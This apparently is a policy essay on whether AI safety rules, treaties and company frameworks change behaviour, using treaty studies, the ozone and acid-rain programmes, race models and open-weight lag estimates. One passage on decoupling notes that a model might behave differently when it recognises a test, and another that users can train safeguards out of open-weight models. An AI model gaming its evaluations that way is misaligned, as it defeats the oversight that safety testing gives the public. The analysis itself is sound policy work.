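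In these respects AI has more in common with biology, where the same factory can make vaccines or weapons and a small sample can grow into a large stock. Negotiators spent years drafting inspection rules for the Biological Weapons Convention. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the US rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch violators and would put commercial secrets at risk. AI companies have the same worry about secrets when they negotiate with outside evaluators.

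Inspectors of AI systems would have some advantages over arms inspectors. They could test the model itself, whereas arms inspectors don't detonate warheads. Computers can also keep detailed logs of a training run, which are useful if inspectors can trust them. And a government can order a company on its own territory to admit inspectors, which it can't do to a rival state. Checks between countries would be much harder, and no AI agreement appears to let one government's inspectors into another country's data centres.

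The covered warheads are a useful model for the dispute over secrecy, because the host could hide the design while the inspector verified the one thing the treaty limited. Similarly, under METR's agreement with Anthropic, evaluators can't see the models' architecture but can study their risks. This approach works only if the parties agree in advance on what the inspector must be able to see, and AI companies and evaluators haven't settled that.

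One defector revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, and another helped to expose Iraq's. The whistleblower protections in California's and Connecticut's frontier AI laws may therefore matter as much as formal audits, especially for work that a company never declares.

New START also let the inspecting side choose which missile to examine, so a country that cheated on any of them risked being caught. METR has no such choice, because it can look for misaligned behaviour only in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If evaluators could pick any run at short notice, even a few inspections a year would give a developer some reason to be careful with every run.

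## Which adopted rules change behaviour

Governments have signed more than 250,000 treaties, on subjects from tariffs to children's rights, and researchers have estimated the effects of some of them. If certain kinds of treaty reliably change what countries do, a count of those treaties would be informative, and AI rules with the same features would deserve more credit than others.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

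In 2022, a team led by Steven Hoffman, a global health lawyer at York University in Canada, published the first attempt to combine research across fields on whether international treaties work, in the journal *PNAS*. The team went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations, Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine, and the team analysed 53 treaties, co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

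Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* compares four features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as fines or expulsion, did better.

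Trade treaties worked with or without such mechanisms. One likely reason is that a country can raise its own tariffs if its partner cheats, as in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues. AI companies have no obvious equivalent, because a developer that breaks a safety promise doesn't lose anything its rivals were giving it.

The result for transparency is discouraging for the US laws on frontier developers, which consist largely of disclosure requirements. But it may not carry over to them, because treaties bind countries, and a state court can fine a company far more easily than an international court can fine a country. The result for enforcement also needs caution, because countries may accept penalties only in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case the penalties would explain little of their compliance.

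Studies that measured a treaty's effects from signing found the largest effects, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into legal force found none. Poirier suggests that negotiations change governments' behaviour through publicity and contact between officials. Many countries may also reform before they sign, as future signatories of the IMF's rules did. Under either explanation, the later legal steps, which treaty tallies often record, add little.

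### How the team combined the results

A study of torture and a study of tariffs measure different things, so averaging them requires a common scale. Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016), in *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, planned to use the standardised mean difference:

standardised mean difference = difference in average outcome ÷ standard deviation of the outcome

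The standard deviation measures how much the outcome ordinarily varies. If it is 8 years for life expectancy, and people in a treaty's member states live 2 years longer than others, the standardised difference is 0.25. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

The plan was then to average the studies' results, giving more weight to precise ones and allowing the true effect to differ between treaties. A meta-regression would also test whether treaties with particular features, such as enforcement, had larger effects.

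For the published synthesis, according to Poirier and Hoffman, the team converted the results to Z-statistics:

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

A Z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, the typical size of the error that chance produces in the estimate. It therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Suppose two treaties each produce a standardised difference of 0.1. With 50 observations in each group, Z is about 0.5, which could easily be due to chance, but with 5,000 in each group, Z is about 5, which chance alone would very rarely produce.

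Trade researchers usually have far more data than others because they can study pairs of countries. With 150 countries, there are 150 observations a year on torture but 11,175 on trade between pairs. The real advantage is smaller because pairs that share a country aren't independent. But unless an analyst corrects for sample size, trade treaties will look more effective than human rights treaties even when both have the same effect.

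### Which treaties researchers study, and what counts as success

The 53 treaties aren't a random sample, because researchers study treaties whose results someone has already measured. Customs offices have recorded trade for centuries, but data on the environment are much scarcer. According to *Challenges in assessing the effects of environmental governance systems on conservation outcomes*, only 34 of 1,067 articles evaluated a type of environmental governance and reported its results for wildlife or people. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may look ineffective because researchers haven't studied them rigorously enough.

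Researchers also have to decide which effects a treaty was meant to have. Poirier and Hoffman list lower child labour and easier migration under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), among the largest "intended" effects on social and civil liberties. The GATT contains no rules on either subject. Less child labour is a good outcome, but it is a stretch to call it an intended effect of a tariff agreement.

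The GATT may not have caused these changes at all. In *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) took 94 statistical analyses from 16 published studies of outcomes with little connection to trade, such as torture and literacy. They added a variable to each analysis for whether a country belonged to the GATT or WTO. By chance alone, membership should have been statistically significant in about nine analyses, but it was significant in about 32 (34%).

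The same test, repeated with a treaty on trade in endangered species, again found far too many effects. Joining that treaty appeared to cut infant mortality by 8.1%. Common statistical corrections did not solve the problem and sometimes created new false results. The most likely cause is the selection effect.

This weakens the more surprising findings about individual treaties, including findings of harm. Hoffman's team linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour and worse human rights ratings. Nearly every country ratified that convention within a decade, leaving few non-members for comparison. Human rights monitors may also have become stricter over time, as the political scientist Christopher Fariss has argued, which would lower a country's ratings even if its conduct hadn't changed.

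The disappointing average effect of treaties outside trade is harder to explain away, because selection usually makes a treaty look more effective than it is. If environmental treaties still show no clear effect, the typical one probably does little. There are exceptions, though, and the ozone agreements are the best example.

### How the ozone treaties worked

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Ritchie and Roser explain in *International Environmental Treaties Data Introduction* that governments adopted the Vienna Convention in 1985, but that it didn't require concrete action.

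The binding limits came in the Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries negotiated in 1987. It originally required industrialised countries only to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s, but members soon tightened it. Industrialised countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*.

The Vienna Convention had 29 members in 1988 and 174 in 2000, and in 2009 it became the first convention that every country had ratified. CFC production fell sharply over the same period. Membership would therefore correlate almost perfectly with cuts in CFCs, but a different treaty, the Montreal Protocol, required those cuts.

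Five features of the Montreal Protocol helped to turn signatures into cuts.

- **Few producers:** A small number of chemical companies made the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments could restrict those companies' output instead of policing millions of refrigerators. The protocol started with the industrialised countries that consumed the most, as the International Science Council notes.
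- **Substitutes:** DuPont said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives within about five years if regulation created a market for them. A company that expected to sell the replacement had less reason to fight the limits. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the protocol to reduce those too.
- **Trade measures:** Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members and later to stop exporting to them. Each new member therefore made it more expensive to stay out, so the growth in membership itself led other countries to join.
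- **Funding:** In 1990 members set up a fund to pay the extra costs of poorer countries. China and India joined only after the others had agreed to it.
- **Measurement:** Governments report CFCs in tonnes, and scientists can check the reports by measuring the gases in the air.

In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one major CFC had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the government cracked down. The gas can be measured in the atmosphere even if a state hides the plant that made it, an advantage arms inspectors rarely have.

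Downs and colleagues would ask what countries would have done without the protocol. In 1997 the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued that countries were willing to make the early cuts anyway. US officials had estimated that even if the United States cut CFCs alone, its benefits would be dozens of times the cost. That explains why the United States wanted limits, but not why poorer countries gave up a cheap and useful chemical within about 20 years. The protocol's fund and trade restrictions probably made much of the difference for them.

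### When organisations adopt policies for show

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal policies because outsiders expect them to. Having these policies makes a company look responsible and helps it attract investors, customers and staff. Following them all might disrupt its work, so it keeps them on paper and carries on much as before. Meyer and Rowan called this *decoupling*.

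Investors sometimes reward companies for such policies. In 1998 James Westphal and Edward Zajac found that share prices of large US companies rose when the companies announced plans to tie executives' pay to long-term performance, even if they never used the plans. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments may similarly sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

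Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling in 2012. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule but doesn't follow it, as when xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. In means–ends decoupling, an organisation follows the rule, but doing so does little to achieve the rule's goal.

Means–ends decoupling is harder to detect, because every record shows compliance. A developer could run every test in its safety framework and publish the results, but if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the public is no safer. Bromley and Powell expected this kind of decoupling to spread as outsiders demanded more audits and reports. An organisation under close scrutiny can't easily ignore a rule, but it can put a great deal of effort into activities with no established benefit. Scores for how fully companies keep their commitments would then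 rise even though risk had not fallen.

Decoupling of rules from practice isn't always permanent. András Tilcsik described in 2010 how a government agency in a post-communist country adopted a new budgeting method largely for show. The agency hired people trained in the method and began to use it as they gained influence. AI companies that hire safety staff to satisfy a pledge could change in the same way, provided the staff stay long enough and have some say over releases.

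### When rules outgrow the people who carry them out

A government can also adopt rules sincerely but lack the staff to carry them out. Christoph Knill, Yves Steinebach and other political scientists call the growth in the stock of rules *policy accumulation*. It happens because politicians gain from announcing new rules and rarely gain from repealing old ones. The agencies that carry out the rules often don't grow as fast, so overloaded officials neglect or delay some duties to perform others, which Knill and Steinebach call triage.

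Suppose an enforcement office has 10,000 working hours a year. Each law takes 200 hours for guidance and paperwork, whether or not the office enforces it, and another 800 to enforce fully.

| Laws | Hours on guidance and paperwork | Hours left for enforcement | Laws the office could fully enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 7.5 |
| 30 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 5 |

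The number of laws triples while enforcement halves. The office could still do more good with 30 laws if it picked the five most valuable to enforce, and some companies would obey the rest without being checked. Even so, the number of laws would be a very misleading measure of what the office was doing.

New York City's hiring law had this problem from the start, and conservation treaties have similar difficulties. According to *Improving the role of global conservation treaties in addressing contemporary threats*, treaties that could help lions have limited effect in countries that implement them badly, for example because of corruption.

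Environmental treaties may also accumulate without solving the problems they address. In a 2025 comment in *Nature*, Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater described "institutional paralysis", in which treaty bodies hold many meetings and take many decisions with very little effect on the environment, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*. *Global insect decline is the result of wilful political failure* counts at least 32 reports, reviews and treaties on biodiversity targets over 30 years, none of which reversed the losses. That article is openly a call to action, and the losses might have been greater without those efforts, but the count still rose while the problem got worse.

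### When adoption predicts results

The evidence on treaties, climate laws and the hiring law suggests six conditions under which adopting a rule is a reasonable sign that something will improve. The table applies them to California's SB 53 and the promises that companies made at the Seoul summit. The Seoul signatories promised to publish frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds.

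| Condition | SB 53 | Seoul promises | Evidence for the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule requires something new | Partly, since many large developers already had frameworks but had no duty to report incidents to the state | Yes for the 13 companies without a framework | Moderate |
| It limits the cause of the harm | No, it mainly requires disclosure and following one's own framework | On paper, but each company sets its own thresholds | Thin |
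| Outsiders can measure the result | They can see documents but not most conduct | They can see documents but not most conduct | Thin |
| Breaking the rule is costly | Slightly, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Only through bad publicity | Moderate |
| Someone has the staff and money to carry it out | Unclear so far | Companies do, but nobody has the job of checking | Moderate |
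| Those bound by it can afford to comply | Yes | Yes for publishing, perhaps not for halting a model | Thin |

SB 53's most promising parts are the duty to report incidents and the protection for whistleblowers, because both require something new and could reveal conduct that outsiders can't see. Its clearest weakness is its penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is up to $600 million.

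The Seoul promise to publish a document meets the listed conditions much better than the promise to stop a dangerous model. That fits what happened, since most signatories published frameworks, but SaferAI gave those frameworks low scores. This isn't a fair test of the list, though, because the list draws on some of the same evidence.

The case for costly penalties rests mainly on Hoffman's synthesis. In a laboratory experiment, voluntary climate pledges did not reduce emissions (*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*). The case for staff and money rests on New York City's experience, on US agencies that failed to carry out federal orders, and on the finding that climate laws do more in countries with a strong rule of law.

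In Hoffman's synthesis, transparency requirements made no detectable difference to how well treaties worked, which seems to conflict with the condition about measurement. One possible explanation is that under many such requirements governments only report on themselves, whereas scientists could measure CFCs without any government's help. Another is that measurement matters only when someone can punish what it reveals. Both are plausible, but neither has much direct evidence.

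The evidence that rules change behaviour more when compliance is affordable rests heavily on the ozone case. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause also supports this, because some of the security the pledge required was out of reach, much as a CFC ban would have been without substitutes.

The US acid rain programme can be used to check the list because it was not part of the evidence used to draw it up. From 1995, large coal-fired power plants had to hold a permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. Smokestack monitors recorded emissions continuously, and a plant that exceeded its permits paid an automatic fine of $2,000 a ton, far more than a permit cost. The programme met all six conditions, and nearly every plant complied. The power industry's sulphur dioxide emissions fell by about 40% between 1990 and 2007, though some of the cut would have happened anyway because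 cheaper rail transport had made low-sulphur coal more affordable.

The ozone and acid rain rules both met all six conditions, so researchers can't tell from them which conditions were essential. An AI rule that meets three of the six might achieve half as much, or nothing. Researchers could learn more from rules that met all but one.

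## Why the least constrained developer matters more than the count

The acid rain programme started with the coal plants that emitted the most sulphur dioxide. AI lawmakers can't confidently start with the most dangerous developer, because nobody has measured which one that is. A rule can work perfectly on every company it binds and still leave most of the danger in place if it doesn't bind one particular company. Judging a rule therefore requires estimating its *coverage*, which is the share of the risk it reaches rather than the share of companies.

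### The chance that at least one developer fails

Suppose there are n developers, and developer i has a probability pᵢ of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply together". Each (1 − pᵢ) is the chance that one developer gets through the year without a catastrophe, so the product is the chance that they all do.

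Suppose nine of ten developers are careful, each with a 0.2% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, and the tenth has a 10% risk. The chance that all ten avoid a catastrophe in a given year is 0.998⁹ × 0.90, or about 88.4%, so the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 11.6%. The table compares two policies, each of which cuts risk tenfold for the developers it binds.

| Policy | Developers bound | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | In ten years |
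|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 | 11.6% | 71% |
| Bind the nine careful developers | 9 of 10 | 10.2% | 66% |
| Bind only the tenth | 1 of 10 | 2.8% | 24% |

In a tally, the second policy would score nine times as high as the third, although the third removes about six times as much risk. The tenth company is the *least constrained developer*, meaning the capable developer that faces the weakest rules and safeguards. The definition includes only capable developers because a company with no safeguards adds almost nothing to P if its models can't do anything dangerous.

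These numbers favour the argument. If all ten developers had a risk of 1.2%, the total would be about the same (11.4%), but binding nine of them would cut it to 2.3% and binding one would cut it only to 10.4%, so the count would be a good guide. How misleading the count is depends on how unequal the risks are, and the evidence on that is indirect. Developers differ a lot in what their models can do and how seriously they test them, so it would be surprising if their risks were all alike.

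The formula assumes that the developers' failures are independent. They probably aren't, because companies use similar training methods and could share a flaw that none of them has noticed. However the failures are related, the total risk is at least the largest single risk and at most the sum of all the risks. In the unequal example, the total is between 10% and 11.8%, so the assumption makes little difference. It makes a large difference with ten equal developers, where the total could be anywhere from 1.2% to 12%.

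A more serious problem is that the formula treats each pᵢ as fixed, when a rule that binds the nine developers may raise the risk at the tenth.

### Weakest links, sums and best shots

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds a sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest wall, so the other citizens gain nothing by building theirs higher. He called this a weakest-link problem and contrasted it with cases where protection depends on the sum of everyone's contributions, and "best-shot" cases where it depends only on the largest. Scott Barrett applied similar categories to international cooperation in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

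| Kind of problem | Protection depends on | Example outside AI | Closest AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | The least effort anyone makes | Eradicating smallpox | Misuse of models to make weapons |
| Sum | Everyone's efforts added together | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Everyday harms, such as biased hiring tools |
| Best shot | The greatest single effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Finding a flaw in widely used software, so that its makers can fix it |

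Misuse comes close to a weakest-link problem because the attacker chooses the model. Suppose nine models refuse 99% of dangerous requests and a tenth, equally capable, refuses half of them. The average refusal rate is 94%, but someone who knows which model to use will get an answer half the time. Raising the other nine to 99.9% wouldn't change that. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those safeguards protect the public only until someone releases an equally capable model without them.

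One escaped model could be enough for a catastrophe, just as one low sea wall is enough to flood an island. But raising the higher walls wouldn't prevent the flood, while improvements at the careful companies still help a little, because each additional developer adds its own chance of losing control.

Everyday harms from AI mostly grow in proportion to its use. A discriminatory hiring tool does more damage as more employers use it, so a law that binds the companies with 90% of the customers reaches roughly 90% of the problem. Most US state AI laws address such harms, so a count of them is more informative about everyday harms than about catastrophes.

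Safety research combines a best-shot problem with a weakest-link one. If one company finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model, it has in principle solved the problem for everyone, but every capable developer still has to use the method.

### Racing

Competing companies may each cut safety to avoid falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

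A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. The price is a slightly higher chance of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the price:

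s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With µ = 1 and full enmity, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero for two teams and 60% for five. A high µ also makes the race safer, because teams then gain little by skimping on precautions.

Information can raise the risk of disaster. For two hostile teams with µ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each learns its own capability, and stays at 67% if each also learns the other's. This is slightly awkward for safety institutes that publish comparisons of rival models. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that lowers enmity.

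"Racing to the Precipice" doesn't work out what happens when a rule binds only one team, but its assumptions are enough to calculate it. Suppose there are two hostile teams, µ = 1, and neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. If a rule forces one team to be completely safe, the unregulated team can take smaller risks and still have a good chance of winning, so it raises its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%.

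The result changes if the unregulated team doesn't believe in the danger and keeps its safety at 0.2 whatever its rival does. If the rival's safety is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 73%. If a law forces the rival to be completely safe, the chance rises to 78%, because the unregulated team wins 98% of the time instead of 76%.

This is essentially Anthropic's case for dropping its pledge to pause. Whether it is right depends on how Anthropic's rivals would respond, which can't be determined from the model. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release AI systems every few months and can see what happens to one another.

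### Activity moving elsewhere

A rule can also push risky activity to places it doesn't reach. The best evidence comes from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that set binding emissions limits for industrialised countries but not for developing ones.

In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) looked for the effect in trade by calculating the carbon dioxide that exporting countries emitted to make the goods they sold to each importer. Their column on an earlier version describes data on 38 countries and 12 sectors from 1995 to 2005. The journal version reports that a country's binding limits raised the carbon embodied in its imports from countries without limits by around 8%, and that these imports became about 3% more emission-intensive.

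Felbermayr's other results are more pessimistic. Felbermayr (2018) compared 1995–2000 with 2004–2007 and concluded that Kyoto cut the emissions countries produced at home but didn't affect their carbon footprints, which include the emissions behind the goods they import. To deal with the selection effect, he used ratification of the International Criminal Court treaty as an instrument, because countries that join one treaty tend to join others, but joining a criminal court shouldn't itself change emissions. Finding no effect on footprints doesn't prove there was none, but a tally of countries meeting their Kyoto targets wouldn't have measured footprints at all.

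There is little direct evidence of leakage in AI beyond cases like the employer that stopped using hiring tools for jobs in New York City and kept them elsewhere. But leakage could do more damage in AI than in climate policy, because a dangerous request becomes more dangerous when it moves to a model with weaker safeguards, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a factory emits it.

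Suppose 1,000 people a year want an AI's help with a serious crime. Of these, 900 try well-guarded models, which help 2% of them, and 100 try a poorly guarded model, which helps half. In total, 68 people get help (18 + 50). The careful companies then improve their safeguards so that their models help only 0.2%. If nobody switches models, the total falls to about 52. If 100 of the 900 switch to the poorly guarded model, it rises to about 102. If just 33 switch, fewer than 4% of the 900, they cancel the whole gain.

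The people who switch would mostly be those the guarded models refused, so assuming 4% isn't excessive. But some would-be criminals are lazy or badly informed, and a refusal may be enough to stop them.

### Clauses that let a developer relax

Several frontier safety frameworks let a developer take its rivals' weak safeguards into account. The most explicit is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose current version dates from April 2025. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that type of danger. It must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and stay "more protective than the other AI developer".

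Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when the framework appeared. The clause may not last much longer, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The old text said OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical", the highest danger level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, but it still linked to the 2025 update.

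Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published in April, makes rivals' conduct a factor in ordinary decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. For misuse, one consideration is the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If similarly capable models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google DeepMind can also judge its protection of model weights adequate if it is enough to "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models" with similar capabilities or risks.

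These terms are looser than OpenAI's in two ways. Google DeepMind only has to match its rivals on security, and this part of the framework doesn't require it to announce that it has relied on the comparison. The tests for models that can automate AI research omit the passage about other public models, which makes sense because losing control of a model is no safer when a rival controls its own badly.

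Anthropic's policy, now in version 3.4 (July 2026), separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from the stricter measures it thinks the whole industry needs. Anthropic says of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has also made some commitments that apply only if it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same, so its obligations can become stricter if rivals behave well. The policy replaced a pledge to pause, which also had an exception in case rivals were reckless.

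The reasoning about marginal risk is often sound for one company at one moment. If a model that anyone can use already explains how to do something dangerous, a second model that does the same adds little risk. The reasoning causes trouble when several companies use it. Suppose two leading developers block 99% of dangerous requests and a newcomer blocks 60%. One leader drops to 61%, which is still more protective than the newcomer, and the other drops to match it. Each step adds little risk, but the result is three weakly protected models, and a government can no longer solve the problem by shutting down the newcomer.

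OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a relaxation under its clause, and any use of it should be visible because the company has to acknowledge it. Its recent conduct has gone the other way. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that new safety requirements are slowing its releases. So the risk from these clauses is still theoretical, but competition could lead developers to use them.

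### Who is outside the rules in late 2026

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks, none of them from mainland China. It omits Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax, as well as France's Mistral. The list cites an Anthropic policy that the company replaced in February 2026, so one of the missing companies may have published a framework since the list was compiled.

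Developers with no framework on METR's list can still have obligations. Mistral is subject to the EU's AI Act and signed the code of practice. Chinese companies face their internet regulator's security assessments, though these focus on a service's output, such as politically forbidden content. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed an industry alliance's safety commitments, which Western tallies can easily miss. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory went further in July 2025, when it and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk management framework for other developers to use.

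Compute thresholds also leave out some capable models. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that DeepSeek used roughly 3 × 10²⁴ to train its V3 model of December 2024. That is below both thresholds, yet V3 was competitive with leading American models when it came out. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but SB 53 has no similar provision for a developer whose models all fall below its threshold.

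On this evidence, the least constrained developers with highly capable models in late 2026 are probably the Chinese companies that publish their weights. A few of the companies on METR's list may not be much more careful in practice, given how poorly SaferAI rated most of the frameworks.

### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Its developer can't withdraw it or watch how people use it, and a skilled user can remove most of its safeguards with a little extra training. The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones therefore indicates how long the closed companies' safeguards can keep a new capability from becoming widely available.

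Estimates of the gap vary with the method. In late 2024 Epoch AI put it at about a year. In October 2025 it used an index that combines many benchmarks and estimated an average gap of about three months since 2023. A related estimate from the start of 2026 put Chinese models, most of which are open, about seven months behind the American frontier on average. These are Epoch AI's most recent estimates that compare release dates directly, but the field moves quickly and the gap may have changed during 2026.

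All three measure how long an open or Chinese model took to reach a score that a leading model had already reached. They could understate the real gap, because a developer can tune a model to do well on familiar benchmarks or train it on the answers of a stronger closed model. A general index also reveals little about a particular danger, such as hacking.

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking, from general release in April 2026. If open-weight models lag three months behind, an equivalent would have been available by July. A seven-month lag would have put it in November, and a year's lag would put it in April 2027. The UK's AI Security Institute could measure the lag by running the best open models through the same simulated attacks as Mythos.

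### Reasons the least constrained developer may matter less

Few companies have the chips, money and expertise to reach the frontier, so a rule that binds half a dozen of them could cover nearly all the most capable models at any given time. That is a good reason to concentrate regulation on a few developers.

Developers behind the frontier still matter, because danger depends on what a model can do, not on its rank. If the cost of training a model to a given level falls by two-thirds each year, as some estimates of past progress suggest, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $110 million in two years and under $40 million in three. Many more companies could afford that. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, already writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI".

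A constrained leader may also build defences before the others catch up. It could use its model to find software flaws and help the owners fix them, while restricting who else has access to the model. How much this helps depends on how long the others take to catch up. If defenders fixed 15% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, they would have fixed 39% after three months, 68% after seven months and 86% after a year.

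The most careful developer's effort can protect people from the least careful one's model, which is the best argument against treating AI as a pure weakest-link problem. This protection works better for software than for biology, where a new vaccine or a better system for detecting outbreaks may take years. It also fails if someone steals the leader's weights, because the thief then has the leader's model without any lag. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most dangerous models protect their weights against the strongest plausible thieves who are outside a credible safety regime, so each new member of such a regime could make security cheaper for the others.

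Finally, one jurisdiction can bind companies based elsewhere. The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, and many companies prefer one global product to a separate European one. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". OpenAI (2026), dated 28 May, is some evidence of it because it explains how the company's practices fit both the EU code and California's law. However, OpenAI says the document draws on practices it already had, so the EU may have affected the company's documentation more than its practices.

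A foreign seller can also leave. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-handling models in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. The EU has even less power over a company that gives its weights away and has no staff or sales in Europe, since regulators would struggle to collect a fine. They could pressure the websites and cloud services that host such models, which would make the models harder to find but wouldn't remove the copies people already had.

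### Weighting a count

A count becomes more useful if it gives more weight to the developers that matter more:

weighted coverage = Σ(wᵢ × rᵢ) ÷ Σwᵢ

Here Σ means "add up over all developers", wᵢ is the weight of developer i, and rᵢ is 1 if the rule binds that developer and 0 if it doesn't. An ordinary tally gives every developer a weight of 1. The table uses the same ten developers and assumes that the tenth has 28% of the computing power used for training and the others have 8% each.

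| Weight | Coverage if the rule binds the nine | Coverage if it binds only the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (a plain count) | 90% | 10% |
| Computing power | 72% | 28% |
| Yearly risk of catastrophe | 15% | 85% |

Weighting by computing power improves the answer and is fairly practical, because chips and large data centres are hard to hide. It still misses most of the problem here, because the tenth developer is dangerous mainly because of its carelessness. The measure in the bottom row is the one that matters, but calculating it requires risk estimates that nobody has.

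Developers could also be weighted by capability. Most capability scores have no natural zero, so it makes sense to count only the points above the level at which a model starts to be dangerous. Suppose a law binds three developers whose best models score 150, 148 and 145, but not a fourth whose best model scores 140. If danger starts at 130, the weights are 20, 18, 15 and 10, and the law covers 84%. If danger starts at 138, it covers 94%. If every model gains 15 points over the next year, coverage measured from 130 falls from 84% to 80%, although the law hasn't changed. It will keep falling towards 75%, the plain count of three developers in four, as all the models move further past the danger level.

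An average, even a weighted one, can hide the one developer outside the rule, so it should be reported with the score of the most capable model that the rule doesn't cover and the number of months that model trails the leader. If the number of companies with frameworks rose from 12 to 20 while that gap shrank from a year to three months, misuse would probably have become harder to prevent.

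## Whether nonbinding declarations lead to binding rules

Supporters of the AI summits often argue that a declaration changes little by itself but is a first step towards a law or treaty. If they are right, a rising number of declarations is an early sign of binding rules, and a developer that no rule covers today might come under one in a few years.

### How a voluntary text could harden

Lawyers call a rule *hard law* when it is fully binding and *soft law* when it is binding only in part or not at all. An article by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, included in the collection *International Law* (Ku and Diehl 2009), compares rules by whether they create a legal duty, how precise they are, and whether a court or other outside body can apply them. A rule can be hard in one respect and soft in another. The Paris Agreement on climate, for example, obliges each country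 to submit a pledge but not to meet it.

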